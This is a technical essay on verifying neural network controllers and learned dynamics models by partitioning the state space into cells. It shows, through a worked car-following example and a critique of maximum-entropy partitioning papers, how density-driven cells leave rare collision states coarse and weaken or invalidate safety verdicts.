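# How dividing a state space by data density neglects rare states in neural network verification

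## Verifying a neural network by dividing its state space into cells

Verifying a neural network means proving by computation that it behaves as required on every input in some range, not only on those someone has tested. When the network is part of a moving system, such as a car or an aircraft, the requirement usually concerns what happens over time, for example that the car never hits the one ahead. Engineers describe each situation the system can be in with a list of numbers, such as a distance and a speed. Each list is a state, and the set of all states is the state space. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so the state space contains infinitely many states and a computer cannot check them one by one. A common solution is to divide the space into finitely many regions, or cells, and prove something about each cell as a whole. The division is a partition if the cells cover the space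 without overlapping. What a verifier can prove depends largely on the size of the cells and where the small ones are.

### The network as controller and as model

A neural network can control a moving system by taking its state as input and outputting an action. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) study networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. The networks replace a large numeric lookup table and need about a thousandth of its storage.

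A network can also model the motion itself. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, write such a model as x(k+1) = Φ(x(k), u(k)), where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is an external input and Φ is a network trained on samples to predict the next state. Their test case is human handwriting, for which there are many recordings but no convenient equation.

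A verifier handles a neural network controller and a learned model of the dynamics in much the same way. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the next state as f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller and f is the dynamics. Either or both may be networks, and the verifier works on the combined map from one state to the next. If f is a learned model, however, the proof is about the model, and it applies to the physical system only to the extent that the model's error can be bounded. Yang and colleagues account for this error with a margin. If the learned model Φ never differs from the true dynamics by more than ε, and the predicted next states all lie inside one cell and at least ε from its boundary, then the real system also moves to that cell. The bound ε must hold over the whole starting cell, including the parts where the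 network saw hardly any training data.

### Why tests of single states are not enough

The obvious alternative is simulation, which means running the system from a chosen starting state and checking whether it fails. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies widely on such sampling because it scales well, but that it cannot give a formal guarantee. One failed run shows that the system is unsafe, but successful runs, however many, don't rule out a failure from a starting state between those tested.

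Katz and colleagues plot their network's advice by evaluating it at a finite number of states. In one region of the plot, the advice appears always to be "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", but different advice could occur between the plotted points, so they check the region with a verification tool. Early in the project, their method also exposed a bounds error in the process that produced the policy, which they think would have been easy to overlook.

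Simulation is still useful for finding failures. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a yearly comparison of tools for systems with neural controllers. According to the report, the tool CORA starts on most problems by simulating random runs, and it attempts to prove safety only if none of them breaks the requirement.

### From infinitely many states to a finite graph

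To prove something about whole cells, engineers build an abstraction, a finite model whose states are the cells and whose transitions link each cell to the cells that can follow it. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the construction as a workflow. A toy system from *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) is small enough to work through by hand. Its state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and at each step x becomes x².

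The first step is to choose which region of the state space to divide into cells. In the toy system, this is the interval from 0 to 1. In a real system, it depends on a judgement about where the system will operate, and mistakes in that judgement are hard to see later. Yang and colleagues derive the region from the samples, which excludes any state outside the range of the data before the region is divided.

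**Divide it.** Five cells of width 0.2 will do.

**A verifier computes where each cell can lead.** A cell's one-step reachable set contains every state the system can reach in one step from somewhere in that cell. If each step squares the state, the cell from 0.6 to 0.8 leads exactly to the interval from 0.36 to 0.64. For a network, the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, which contains every real next state and possibly some that cannot occur. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe replaces each nonlinear operation in the network with straight-line lower and upper bounds that hold over the whole cell. It combines these bounds through the network and returns a box that encloses all the next states. Smaller cells give tighter boxes because the straight lines lie closer to the true curve.

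When the controller picks from a short list of actions, Katz and colleagues take the extra step of computing which actions the network could choose somewhere in the cell. They then treat each of these actions as possible everywhere in the cell.

**Draw the transitions.** Each cell gets an arrow to every cell that its reachable set, or the over-approximation of it, touches. For the toy system the result is:

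| Cell | States | Next states | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 | 4, 5 |

We can check the property by following the graph's arrows. Suppose the requirement is that a system starting between 0.4 and 0.6 never rises above 0.6. The arrows from cell 3 lead to cells 1 and 2, the arrow from cell 2 leads to cell 1, and the arrow from cell 1 leads back to itself. The system therefore never reaches cells 4 and 5, which cover the states above 0.6. Checking four arrows is enough to prove the requirement for infinitely many starting states and for all future time. Real requirements are longer, but a program called a model checker explores the graph just as exhaustively. In one example from Peper and colleagues, a simple vehicle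 must get within 8 units of a goal while staying in bounds and more than 5 units from an obstacle.

If no path in the graph breaks the requirement, no real trajectory can break it either, because every step of a real trajectory corresponds to an arrow in the graph. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe, as long as the cells cover the region and every possible transition has an arrow. If an arrow is missing, a real failure can go undetected.

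The converse does not hold, because the graph may contain paths that no trajectory follows. Cell 4 has an arrow to itself, so on the graph the system could stay above 0.6 forever, although two squarings take any number below 0.8 to less than 0.41. A violation that exists only in the abstraction is a false alarm. An abstraction also needs enough resolution to be useful. A partition with a single cell is sound, but as Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out, it returns the entire state space as the answer for every start.

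If the system is partly random, the cells stay the same, but the transitions between them have probabilities. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes both finite models with exact transition probabilities and finite models that give only a lower and upper bound on each probability.

### The cost of resolution

A grid that divides each of n state variables into k intervals has kⁿ cells. This exponential growth with n is called the curse of dimensionality. Ten intervals per variable give 100 cells in two dimensions, 1,000 in three and a million in six. Halving the cell width along every axis multiplies the total by 2ⁿ, which is 4 in two dimensions and 64 in six.

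The number of cells becomes a problem even with few state variables. The vehicle in Peper and colleagues has only three, two for position and one for heading. With 60 intervals per axis, or 216,000 cells, their least computationally demanding method of computing transitions verified only about 22 per cent of the cells that were actually safe. Katz and colleagues calculate that a uniform grid at their finest resolution would need 236 million cells, even for a reduced version of the aircraft problem that fixes the other aircraft's vertical speed. Faster hardware offers limited help. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once, but going from 10 to 100 intervals per axis in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by a million.

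Some methods avoid a grid by following one set of starting states forward in time. The benchmarks in Sasaki and colleagues include a car that follows another under a neural controller. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. CORA proved in about three seconds of computing time that the follower keeps a safe distance when the leader brakes. The proof covers five seconds of driving, from starting states in which each car's speed is known to within 0.2 m/s and both accelerations are zero. To cover every combination of speeds and gaps, an engineer would probably have to divide the starting states into cells. On another benchmark, a robot that steers around an obstacle, CORA could verify the conventionally trained controller only by splitting repeatedly.

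Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove that, however the cells are arranged, the number needed for a fixed level of average accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. They measure accuracy by how far the trajectories allowed by the abstraction can stray from the real one, averaged over starting states. Building the abstraction from data makes the problem worse, according to Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*. Their method splits the model into factors and needed up to 23 times less memory than an unfactored model. In six dimensions, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 64, which would more than cancel that saving.

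### Where the small cells should go

Using small cells everywhere takes too much computation, so they have to be limited to certain regions. Katz and colleagues use them where the controller's action changes, and Li and colleagues use them where the computed bounds are still too loose to show whether the property holds. Yang and colleagues base the division on data, using maximum-entropy partitioning, which keeps splitting cells where samples are plentiful.

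There are decent reasons to divide a state space by data density. *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems* (2023) trains a small network for each cell and assumes that each cell holds enough samples to do so. Following the data also concentrates effort on the states the system visits most. But recordings come mostly from ordinary operation, and accidents tend to begin outside it, which raises the question of how sizing cells by data density affects a safety verdict.

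In an invented example, one car follows another. The state consists of the gap between them (0 to 80 m) and their closing speed (−10 to 10 m/s, positive when the gap is shrinking). There are 10,000 recorded samples. The data density in a part of the state space is the number of samples there per unit of volume, where one unit is 1 m of gap times 1 m/s of closing speed.

| Gap | Samples | Share of samples | Share of state space | Data density |
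|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 m | 7,000 | 70% | 50% | 8.75 |
| 20 to 40 m | 2,700 | 27% | 25% | 6.75 |
| Below 20 m | 300 | 3% | 25% | 0.75 |

The last row covers the gaps at which collisions happen. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 40 m or more leaves at least four seconds before contact, while a gap below 20 m leaves less than two. Yet the data are almost twelve times denser in the far band than in the near one. States with a gap below 20 m are rare states in this data set, meaning that they lie in a region with few or no samples. Rare states can be harmless or dangerous. A car 5 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s is about to crash, while a car 18 m behind and falling back at 3 m/s is in no danger. Both belong to the same 3 per cent of the data, and a partition that makes its cells small only where samples are plentiful is unlikely to separate them.

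## Splitting cells where the samples are dense

Yang and colleagues divide the state space using maximum-entropy partitioning, originally a tool for detecting faults in machines. The method deliberately leaves sparse regions coarse, which was a sensible choice for fault detection.

### Origins in fault detection

A fault detector of this kind turns a sensor signal into a string of symbols and tracks how often each symbol occurs. An engineer divides the signal's range into cells and assigns a symbol to each. *Symbolic time series analysis via wavelet-based partitioning* (Rajagopalan and Ray, 2006) replaced the equal-width cells of their earlier work with cells that hold equal numbers of samples. Rajagopalan and Ray thought it intuitively more reasonable to divide "information-rich" regions finely and sparse ones coarsely.

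For a single variable, the method sorts the samples in ascending order and cuts the list into k runs with equal numbers of samples, each of which defines a cell. In the car example, with k = 4 and the samples spread evenly inside each band, the cells for the gap run from 0 to 36 m, 36 to 51 m, 51 to 66 m and 66 to 80 m. Each cell holds 2,500 samples and has one symbol, so the same symbol covers every gap from contact to 36 m.

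To choose k, Rajagopalan and Ray use Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the samples fill the cells:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all samples that lie in cell i, and H is measured in bits. H is 0 when one cell holds all the samples. It reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all k cells hold the same number of samples, which gives the method its name. Rajagopalan and Ray add one cell at a time and stop when the next cell would raise H by less than a threshold. Going from two cells to three adds 0.58 bits, while going from 31 to 32 adds only 0.05.

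Rajagopalan, Ray and colleagues (2007), in *Pattern identification in dynamical systems via symbolic time series analysis*, set the cell boundaries using data from normal operation and keep them for all later data. Every symbol is then equally frequent while the machine is healthy, and even a small shift in the crowded part of the range pushes samples across a boundary and changes the frequencies. A wide cell in a sparse region does little harm here, because a fault that drives the signal into that cell raises its count, and the detector needs only the count. A safety proof, however, may have to distinguish between two states inside the wide cell.

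The 2007 paper also extends the method to several variables, for instance by sorting the samples by their distance from the centre of the data, which produces concentric rings. Rajagopalan and colleagues warn that one type of partition is very unlikely to suit all data, but the method still spread. *A textual transform of multivariate time-series for prognostics* (2017) uses it to predict failures and describes the same trade-off, with finer cells where data are plentiful and coarser cells where they are less frequent.

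*Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data* (2003) questions the use of entropy to choose cells, because with enough cells every sample can land in a cell of its own. Entropy is then at its maximum, but the symbols reveal nothing about the dynamics. The paper proposes choosing cells so that states with similar symbol sequences also lie close together in the state space. In response, Rajagopalan and colleagues compared their method with this alternative on three laboratory machines. Their method ran about 100,000 times faster and detected anomalies about as well.

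In 2023, Yang and Xiang applied the idea to neural networks in *Modeling Dynamical Systems with Neural Hybrid System Framework via Maximum Entropy Approach*. A small network models the motion in each cell, as in the group's earlier *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems*, but the samples now determine the cells, which had previously formed a four-by-three grid. As a result, they write, "regions with sparse information are allocated fewer partitions". A partition here is a single cell, and information is, in practice, the number of samples.

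### The algorithm

Sorting works for one variable but has no obvious equivalent for several. Yang and Xiang therefore keep the entropy and cut boxes in half instead. The algorithm starts with a single box around all the samples and a threshold ε, and then repeats four steps:

1. Among all remaining cells, find the one with the longest side.
2. Cut it in two at the midpoint of that side.
3. Count the samples in each half and compute how much the cut raises the entropy H of the whole partition.
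4. If H rises by at least ε, keep the two halves as new cells. If not, undo the cut and set the cell aside for good.

It ends when no remaining cell passes the test. The final partition consists of the cells still in play together with those set aside.

Unlike in the 2006 result, the cells can hold very different numbers of samples, and some may hold none, because a midpoint cut ignores where the samples are. Entropy now determines only whether to keep a cut, not where the boundaries go.

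The algorithm compares the lengths of a cell's sides in whatever units the data use. In the car example it starts with the gap, because 80 is more than 20. If the gap were in kilometres, it would start with the closing speed. The order matters because the algorithm tries each cell only once, so if a cut along the longest side fails, it does not try another side.

### Why a cell with few samples stays whole

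The formula for H determines exactly which cells the algorithm can cut. Suppose a cell holds a share m of all samples, and a cut puts a fraction a of them in one half and 1 − a in the other. Before the cut, the cell contributes −m log₂ m to H. After it, the two halves contribute

−am log₂(am) − (1−a)m log₂((1−a)m).

Writing each logarithm of a product as a sum gives −m log₂ m again, plus a remainder. The remainder is the rise in entropy:

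ΔH = m · h(a), where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1−a) log₂(1−a).

The factor h(a) is the binary entropy of the cut. It equals 1 when the samples divide evenly, 0.47 when they divide 90 to 10, 0.08 when they divide 99 to 1, and 0 when they all lie on one side. It is never more than 1, so a cut can raise H by at most m bits.

At a threshold of 0.04, which Yang and colleagues use in their later papers, a cell with less than 4 per cent of the samples therefore stays whole wherever its samples lie. The formula does not include the cell's volume, so a cell with 3.9 per cent of the samples stays whole even if it covers half the state space. The limit is 4 per cent with base-2 logarithms, which Yang and Xiang use. The later papers print "log" without a base, and if their code uses natural logarithms, the limit rises to 5.8 per cent.

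Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because m is a share. With ten times as many recordings of ordinary driving, m for the near band in the car example would still be 3 per cent.

The threshold also caps the total number of cells. K cells require K − 1 cuts, each of which adds at least ε to H, and H cannot exceed log₂ K. At ε = 0.04, this allows at most 190 cells, however many variables the state has. Yang, Mo and Xiang, in *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Interpretable Transition System Abstraction* (2025), list an excessive number of cells in high dimensions among the method's limitations. A fixed threshold rules this out, so they presumably mean the case where an engineer lowers the threshold to keep the cells small.

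### The formula in print and the rule in use

The papers of 2023 and 2024 print a different formula for the rise in entropy. It divides by the number of samples in the cell, where the derivation above divides by the number in the whole data set. The factor m then disappears and only h(a) remains. (The 2023 version also lacks a minus sign, so its values come out negative although the text describes them as positive.)

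The difference matters a great deal for rare states. Under the printed formula, splitting a cell with just two samples, one in each half, gains a full bit, so the algorithm splits it. At a threshold of 0.04, it would leave a cell whole only if more than 99.5 per cent of the cell's samples lay in one half. Sparse regions would also get small cells if they held a few samples.

The evidence favours the rule with the factor m. The 2025 article defines the rise as the entropy of the whole partition after the cut minus the entropy before it, which gives m · h(a). The choice of ε in the 2023 paper also supports this rule. Yang and Xiang set ε so that ε times the number of samples equals 40. Under the rule with m, the algorithm can cut a cell only if it contains at least 40 samples, which is a natural requirement, whereas the number 40 has no clear meaning under the printed formula.

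The reported numbers of cells are the best evidence of which denominator was used. In one experiment in the 2025 article, 160,000 samples and a threshold of 0.04 produced 11 cells. The printed formula would stop there only if each of the 11 cells had more than 99.5 per cent of its samples in one half, which is hard to believe. Anyone reusing someone else's code should still check which denominator it uses, because that determines whether the 4 per cent limit exists.

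### What the experiments produced

Most of the tests use the LASA data set, which contains hand drawings of 30 shapes, and the state is the position of the pen in the plane. The other test system is a limit cycle, in which a simulated point spirals onto a ring and keeps circling. The samples come from different sources in different experiments, and the source determines which states count as rare.

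| Experiment | Source of the samples | Threshold | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Xiang, limit cycle | Simulated runs, also used as training data | 40 samples | 56 |
| Yang and Xiang, two handwritten shapes | Recorded training data | 40 samples | 50 and 94 |
| Yang and colleagues (2024), two handwritten shapes | 20 randomly generated trajectories | 0.04 | 28 and 27 |
| Yang and colleagues (2025), cells for training networks | Recorded training data | 0.04 | 37 |
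| Yang and colleagues (2025), cells for verification | 400 simulated runs of the trained model, 400 steps each | 0.04 | 11 |

The 2024 paper prints its threshold as 4×e⁻², which is 0.54. This must be a misprint for the 4×10⁻² in the later article, because a threshold of 0.54 would allow at most five cells. If the samples are spread evenly, a threshold of 0.04 gives 32 cells, each with about 3 per cent of the samples, so the cell counts of 28 and 27 are close to the number expected under the rule with m.

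The 56 cells of the limit cycle are harder to check because the 2023 paper does not give the number of runs. The group's earlier paper on the same system used 50 runs. Its text gives 50 samples per run, 2,500 in all, so repeatedly halving them evenly would stop at 64 cells with about 39 samples each. Its figure caption instead gives 150 samples per run, which would produce considerably more cells.

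In the 2025 article, the two partitions of the same shape serve different purposes. The 37 cells come from the recordings and determine which small network models each region. The 11 cells come from runs of the finished model and are the states of the abstraction on which Yang and colleagues check logical formulas. For the second partition, a rare state is one that the trained model seldom visits, so if the model has wrongly learned to avoid a region, the verification cells there stay large.

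Simulated runs may seem to avoid the problem of uneven data, since the engineer can start them anywhere. The limit cycle shows why they often do not. Yang and Xiang start each run at a random distance of up to 4 from the centre. From their equation for the distance r,

r(k+1) = 1.1 r(k) − 0.1 r(k)³ + 0.1 u(k), with u between −1.3 and 1.7,

it follows that every run is within 2.2 of the centre after one step and stays there. The region beyond 2.2 makes up about three quarters of the square from −4 to 4 on both axes. Each run contributes at most one sample to it, out of 150 according to the paper's caption. So although the starting points are spread widely, more than 99 per cent of the samples fall in the central quarter of the square. Any system that settles quickly will produce data like this, and a good controller is supposed to make its system settle quickly.

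### What the method was built for

Yang and Xiang aimed to reduce computation time, and they succeeded. For the limit cycle, they computed the reachable set over 200 steps from a small square of starting states. This took about 17 hours with a single network of 200 neurons and under nine minutes with the small networks. For a handwritten spoon shape, the time fell from more than 23 hours to 70 seconds. Training for the limit cycle was also 19 times faster, if all the small networks train at the same time.

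The split model was less accurate than the single network, with about four times the average error on the limit cycle and about three times on the spoon shape. Yang and Xiang consider this a small sacrifice, which is fair for a model of ordinary motion. But the error is averaged over samples, so a region with 1 per cent of the samples gets about 1 per cent of the weight, and the model could be badly wrong there without much effect on the reported figure.

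Part of the simplicity comes from merging cells after the splitting. The algorithm combines two cells whenever one small network can fit the samples of both within a set tolerance. This reduced the limit cycle's 56 cells to 27 and the handwriting model's 37 cells to 12. An empty cell adds no error, so it can merge with any cell whose samples the network already fits, and the published procedure does not require the two to be neighbours. The network that models an empty region may therefore have been trained on samples from a distant part of the state space.

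The later papers put more weight on interpretability. A person can look at a graph of 11 cells and see how the handwriting model moves from one part of the page to another, which is impossible to see from a network's weights. *Neural transition system abstraction for neural network dynamical system models* (2025) extends the approach to magnetic levitation, again to make models easier to interpret and to check user-specified properties. The examples in *A Distributed Neural Hybrid System Learning Framework in Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems* (2025) include an industrial robot. To handle more variables, its method first applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the samples vary most, and then splits only the reduced space, so two states that differ only in a discarded direction always share a cell.

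Handwriting has no dangerous states, so the LASA experiments could not have shown how the method treats such states. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in the 2025 article, where they say that the data determine the cells without regard to what a user wants to verify, and that the cells often fail to match the regions of interest.

### Crowded cells that stay whole and states outside the box

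A cell can hold many samples and still not be divided. In the car example, suppose all 3,500 samples with gaps between 60 and 80 m have closing speeds between 0 and 5 m/s. The midpoint of that cell's speed axis is 0 m/s, so cutting there leaves one half empty. H does not rise, so the algorithm undoes the cut and sets the cell aside with 35 per cent of the data inside. A cut at 2.5 m/s would have passed easily, but the algorithm cuts only at midpoints.

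This probably happened in the 2025 handwriting experiment. With 11 cells, at least one must hold at least an eleventh of the samples, or 9 per cent, well above the 4 per cent limit. The algorithm would have left that cell whole only if more than nine tenths of its samples were in one half. So cells are not guaranteed to be small even in the parts of the state space that the model visits most.

The 2024 paper divides a box that runs from the smallest to the largest sampled value of each variable, so a state outside that range belongs to no cell. Suppose the smallest gap between the two cars in the recordings is 2 m. The box then starts at 2 m and leaves out contact between the cars. The graph also doesn't show that the system can reach contact, because its arrows lead only to cells, and every cell is inside the box. Unless the engineer adds a check for sets that leave the box, the analysis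 will miss a gap that shrinks from 3 m to 1 m.

Adding a few extreme samples to enlarge the box can make the partition much worse. Suppose one sample with a gap of 200 m is added to the existing 10,000. The first cut now falls at 100 m, with one sample on the far side. H rises by 0.0015, far below the threshold, so the algorithm sets aside its only cell and returns the entire state space as one cell. At a threshold of 0.04, about 43 of the 10,000 samples would have to lie beyond the midpoint for the first cut to succeed. It is safer to set the region's limits by hand, based on what is physically possible, and then check that the first few cuts succeed.

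### The car example, cut by cut

The method's effect on the two cars is easy to calculate if the samples are spread evenly within each band of gaps. The threshold is 0.04, and when a cell's two sides are equally long, the algorithm splits the cell along the gap dimension.

The first cut, at a gap of 40 m, puts 30 per cent of the samples on the near side and 70 per cent on the far side, which raises H by 0.88 bits. The second cut splits the near cell at 20 m and divides its samples 10 to 90. Since that cell holds 0.3 of all the samples, H rises by 0.3 × 0.47, or 0.14 bits, and both cuts pass.

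The cell below 20 m now holds 3 per cent of the samples. Splitting it can raise H by at most 0.03 bits, so the algorithm stops dividing it and continues to halve the others. In the band from 20 to 40 m, the share per cell falls from 27 per cent to 13.5, 6.75 and then 3.4 per cent, which is below the limit. In the far band, five rounds of halving reduce the share per cell from 70 per cent to 2.2.

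| Gap | Share of state space | Cells | Size of each cell | Samples per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 m | 50% | 32 | 5 m by 5 m/s | 219 |
| 20 to 40 m | 25% | 8 | 5 m by 10 m/s | 338 |
| Below 20 m | 25% | 1 | 20 m by 20 m/s | 300 |

The far band gets 32 of the 41 cells, and the quarter of the state space where collisions happen gets one. Gaps of 62 m and 68 m are in different cells, although neither is urgent. A car 5 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s shares a cell with a car 18 m behind and falling back at 3 m/s.

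A lower threshold produces more cells everywhere but hardly changes how they are distributed. With the 2023 paper's setting, where a cell needs 40 samples before it can be cut, the same data give 256 cells in the far band, 128 in the middle band and 8 below 20 m, so the near band still has only 2 per cent of the cells. Unlike a fixed share, this setting eventually produces smaller cells near the leader as more data of the same kind are added. But each doubling of the near band's cells requires twice as many recordings and also doubles the number of cells in the other two bands.

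## What a coarse cell does to the verdict when transitions are computed

If a verifier computes its transitions from over-approximated reachable sets, a large cell adds impossible collisions to the graph but cannot hide real ones. As a result, the verifier fails to prove that safe states are safe. In the car example, this affects the whole band below 20 m.

### The single cell below 20 m

Suppose each step lasts one second and the closing speed stays constant. After one step, a gap g with closing speed v becomes g − v, and a gap below 0 means the cars have collided. If a cell has gaps from a to b and closing speeds from c to d, its next gaps run from a − d to b − c.

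The cell below 20 m covers closing speeds from −10 to 10 m/s, so the computed gap one second later ranges from −10 to 30 m, and the graph must include an arrow from the cell to a collision. That arrow applies to every state in the cell. A car 19 m behind its leader and falling back at 3 m/s will be 22 m behind after one second, but the verifier cannot rule out a collision for it because it is in this cell.

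The same band would divide into 16 cells of 5 m by 5 m/s. The table compares three of them with the single large cell. Each cell includes its lower limits but not its upper ones.

| Gap | Closing speed | Gap after one second | Collision within one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 m | −10 to 10 m/s | −10 to 30 m | Appears possible |
| 15 to 20 m | −5 to 0 m/s | 15 to 25 m | Impossible |
| 5 to 10 m | 5 to 10 m/s | −5 to 5 m | Possible from half the cell |
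| 0 to 5 m | 5 to 10 m/s | −10 to 0 m | Certain |

The car at 19 m is now in the cell from 15 to 20 m, which the verifier can prove safe. The proof also covers all later seconds, because the closing speed stays negative and so transitions lead only back to the same cell or to cells with larger gaps. A gap above 80 m counts as safe.

Of the 16 small cells, 13 are provably safe for one second. Only an eighth of the near band leads to a collision within a second, the states in which the gap is smaller than the distance the cars close in that time. With the single large cell, the verifier cannot prove that any of the other seven eighths is safe. It can prove one-second safety for all 40 cells above 20 m, but this is clear without a verifier, because the cars close at most 10 m in a second.

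A single cut at a closing speed of 0 would be enough to prove half of the near band safe for all time. The splitting algorithm does not make this cut because the cell holds only 3 per cent of the samples.

The large cell loses further precision if a neural network controls the follower. The method of Katz and colleagues, for example, treats any action the network might take somewhere in a cell as possible in all of the cell's states. The verifier may then have to allow for a follower accelerating 3 m from its leader, even if the network always brakes at that distance.

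Peper and colleagues measured how cell size affects proofs for a neural controller on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to climb a steep hill. They used a much finer analysis to identify the states from which the car really reaches the top. With a uniform grid of 400 cells, they could prove success for 8 per cent of these states, and with 10,000 cells for 84 per cent. The method was sound on both grids, so the coarse grid left many successes unproved but produced no false proofs. A density-driven partition has fine cells where data are dense and coarse cells where they are sparse, so its proofs will tend to fail in the sparse regions.

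### Paths that no run can follow

Some false alarms arise because the computed reachable set is larger than the real one, and a better reachability tool removes these. Others remain even if every computed transition corresponds to a real step.

Suppose the cars must not collide within two seconds, and the follower starts 25 to 30 m behind its leader with a closing speed between 0 and 10 m/s. The graph has an arrow from this cell to the near cell, because a car at 25 m closing at 10 m/s is at 15 m one second later. It also has an arrow from the near cell to a collision, because a car at 3 m closing at 8 m/s is about to crash. Together the arrows form a two-second path to a collision, but no car starting in the first cell can follow it, since even one that starts at 25 m and closes at 10 m/s still has 5 m left after two seconds. The coarse near cell has therefore caused a false alarm for a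 smaller cell outside it.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate the same effect in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* with twelve states in four groups of three. Every run that reaches the third group enters it at state 9, but only state 7 leads on to the fourth group. The graph of groups therefore contains a path through all four that no run takes. Only putting states 7 and 9 in separate groups removes this path.

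For the simple vehicle that has to reach a goal, Peper and colleagues also tried a graph containing only transitions they had seen in simulation, so none was spurious. The share of safe cells they could verify rose only from 22 to 27 per cent. At that resolution, most of the failures evidently came from grouping states, not from loose reachable sets.

### Which verdicts carry over to the system

The graph contains every real run and possibly some extra ones. Extra runs can make a claim about all runs false when it is really true, but they cannot make it true when it is really false. For a claim that some run exists, the reverse holds, because an extra run may be the only one that fits. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*, state the rule for the logic CTL (Computation Tree Logic), which can express both kinds of claim:

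| Claim | True on the graph | False on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| All runs do something | True of the system | Undecided |
| Some run does something | Undecided | False of the system |

Clarke and colleagues show that a proof on the graph is valid for a claim about all runs, such as "no run ever reaches a collision", provided that all states in a cell agree on every basic statement in the requirement. Coarse cells often break this condition. For example, if the follower must keep a gap of at least 5 m, the near cell contains both states that comply and states that do not. Peper and colleagues count such a statement as true in a cell only if it is true of every state there. An engineer who judged the cell by its centre, at 10 m, would count a car 2 m behind its leader as compliant, and the resulting proof could be wrong.

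Claims that some run exists often concern recovery. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a follower in the near cell can get back to a gap of 40 m. The graph shows that it can, because the cell has arrows to larger gaps. A car 5 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s cannot recover in this example, but it shares the cell with cars that are already falling back, so the coarse cell produces false reassurance instead of a false alarm.

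This limit affects most of the published handwriting results. Yang and colleagues report that three formulas are true of their graphs. Two of them are claims that some run exists: for one shape, that a run reaches cell 12, and for the other, that a run goes from cell 4 to cell 16. The graph alone cannot establish either. The third is that every run from the starting cell goes to cell 25 next, which is a claim about all runs. (The caption of the results gives the starting cell as 27 and the text gives it as 28.)

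*Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024), a companion paper, reports the 11-cell experiment described earlier. It finds that two claims about the existence of a run are true and that one claim about all runs, that the next cell is always cell 4, is false. By the rule above, all three claims are undecided, even for the neural model itself. Exact reachable sets would settle the single-step claim about cell 4, but not claims about longer paths. The paper's text and table also list different cells for one of the formulas.

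Neither paper mentions this limit. The claims may still be true, and checking them would take little computation, because one simulated run that visits cell 12 is enough to prove that such a run exists.

Nejati and colleagues describe a way to prove such claims on the graph itself. They mark an arrow as certain if every state in the first cell can move to some state in the second, and as possible if only some can. A path of certain arrows proves that a run exists. In the car example, the cell from 0 to 5 m with closing speeds from 5 to 10 m/s has a certain arrow to a collision. The undivided near cell has no certain arrows, because some of its states lead to a collision, others stay in the cell and others move beyond 20 m, so it is too coarse to prove either that a collision is impossible or that one will occur.

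### Deleting self-loops

Many states in a coarse cell are still inside it one step later, so the cell has a transition to itself, called a self-loop. In the mountain car experiment, 66 per cent of cells had a self-loop on the 400-cell grid, compared with under 4 per cent on the 10,000-cell grid.

A self-loop can prevent a proof that something eventually happens, but it does not prevent a proof that the system never enters a dangerous cell. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow share a cell, the step between them becomes a self-loop, and the graph contains a run that never returns to red.

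Yang and colleagues delete some self-loops for this reason. A self-loop is justified if the cell contains an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Otherwise the system may just need several steps to cross the cell, and the loop wrongly implies that it could stay forever. To tell these cases apart, they look at how long sample runs stay in the cell. They assume that no run has more than n samples in a cell without an invariant set, and they set n to 100.

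This assumption does not justify the deletion. It implies that a stay of more than 100 steps is a sign of an invariant set. Deleting a loop requires the converse, that short stays show there is no invariant set, and the paper gives no argument for it. From the description, a cell seems to lose its loop if no run spent more than 100 steps there, so a cell that no run entered would lose its loop too. The paper describes only 20 random trajectories as sample runs, and these probably give very little evidence about the sparse cells.

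In the near cell of the car example, a follower with a closing speed of exactly 0 keeps the same gap for ever, so the self-loop is justified. Only 1 per cent of starting points in the cell lead to a stay of more than 100 steps, so if 20 runs start at random points, there is an 82 per cent chance that none stays that long. In that case the engineer would delete the loop and could "prove" that the follower always leaves the near band, although a car can tailgate at 10 m indefinitely.

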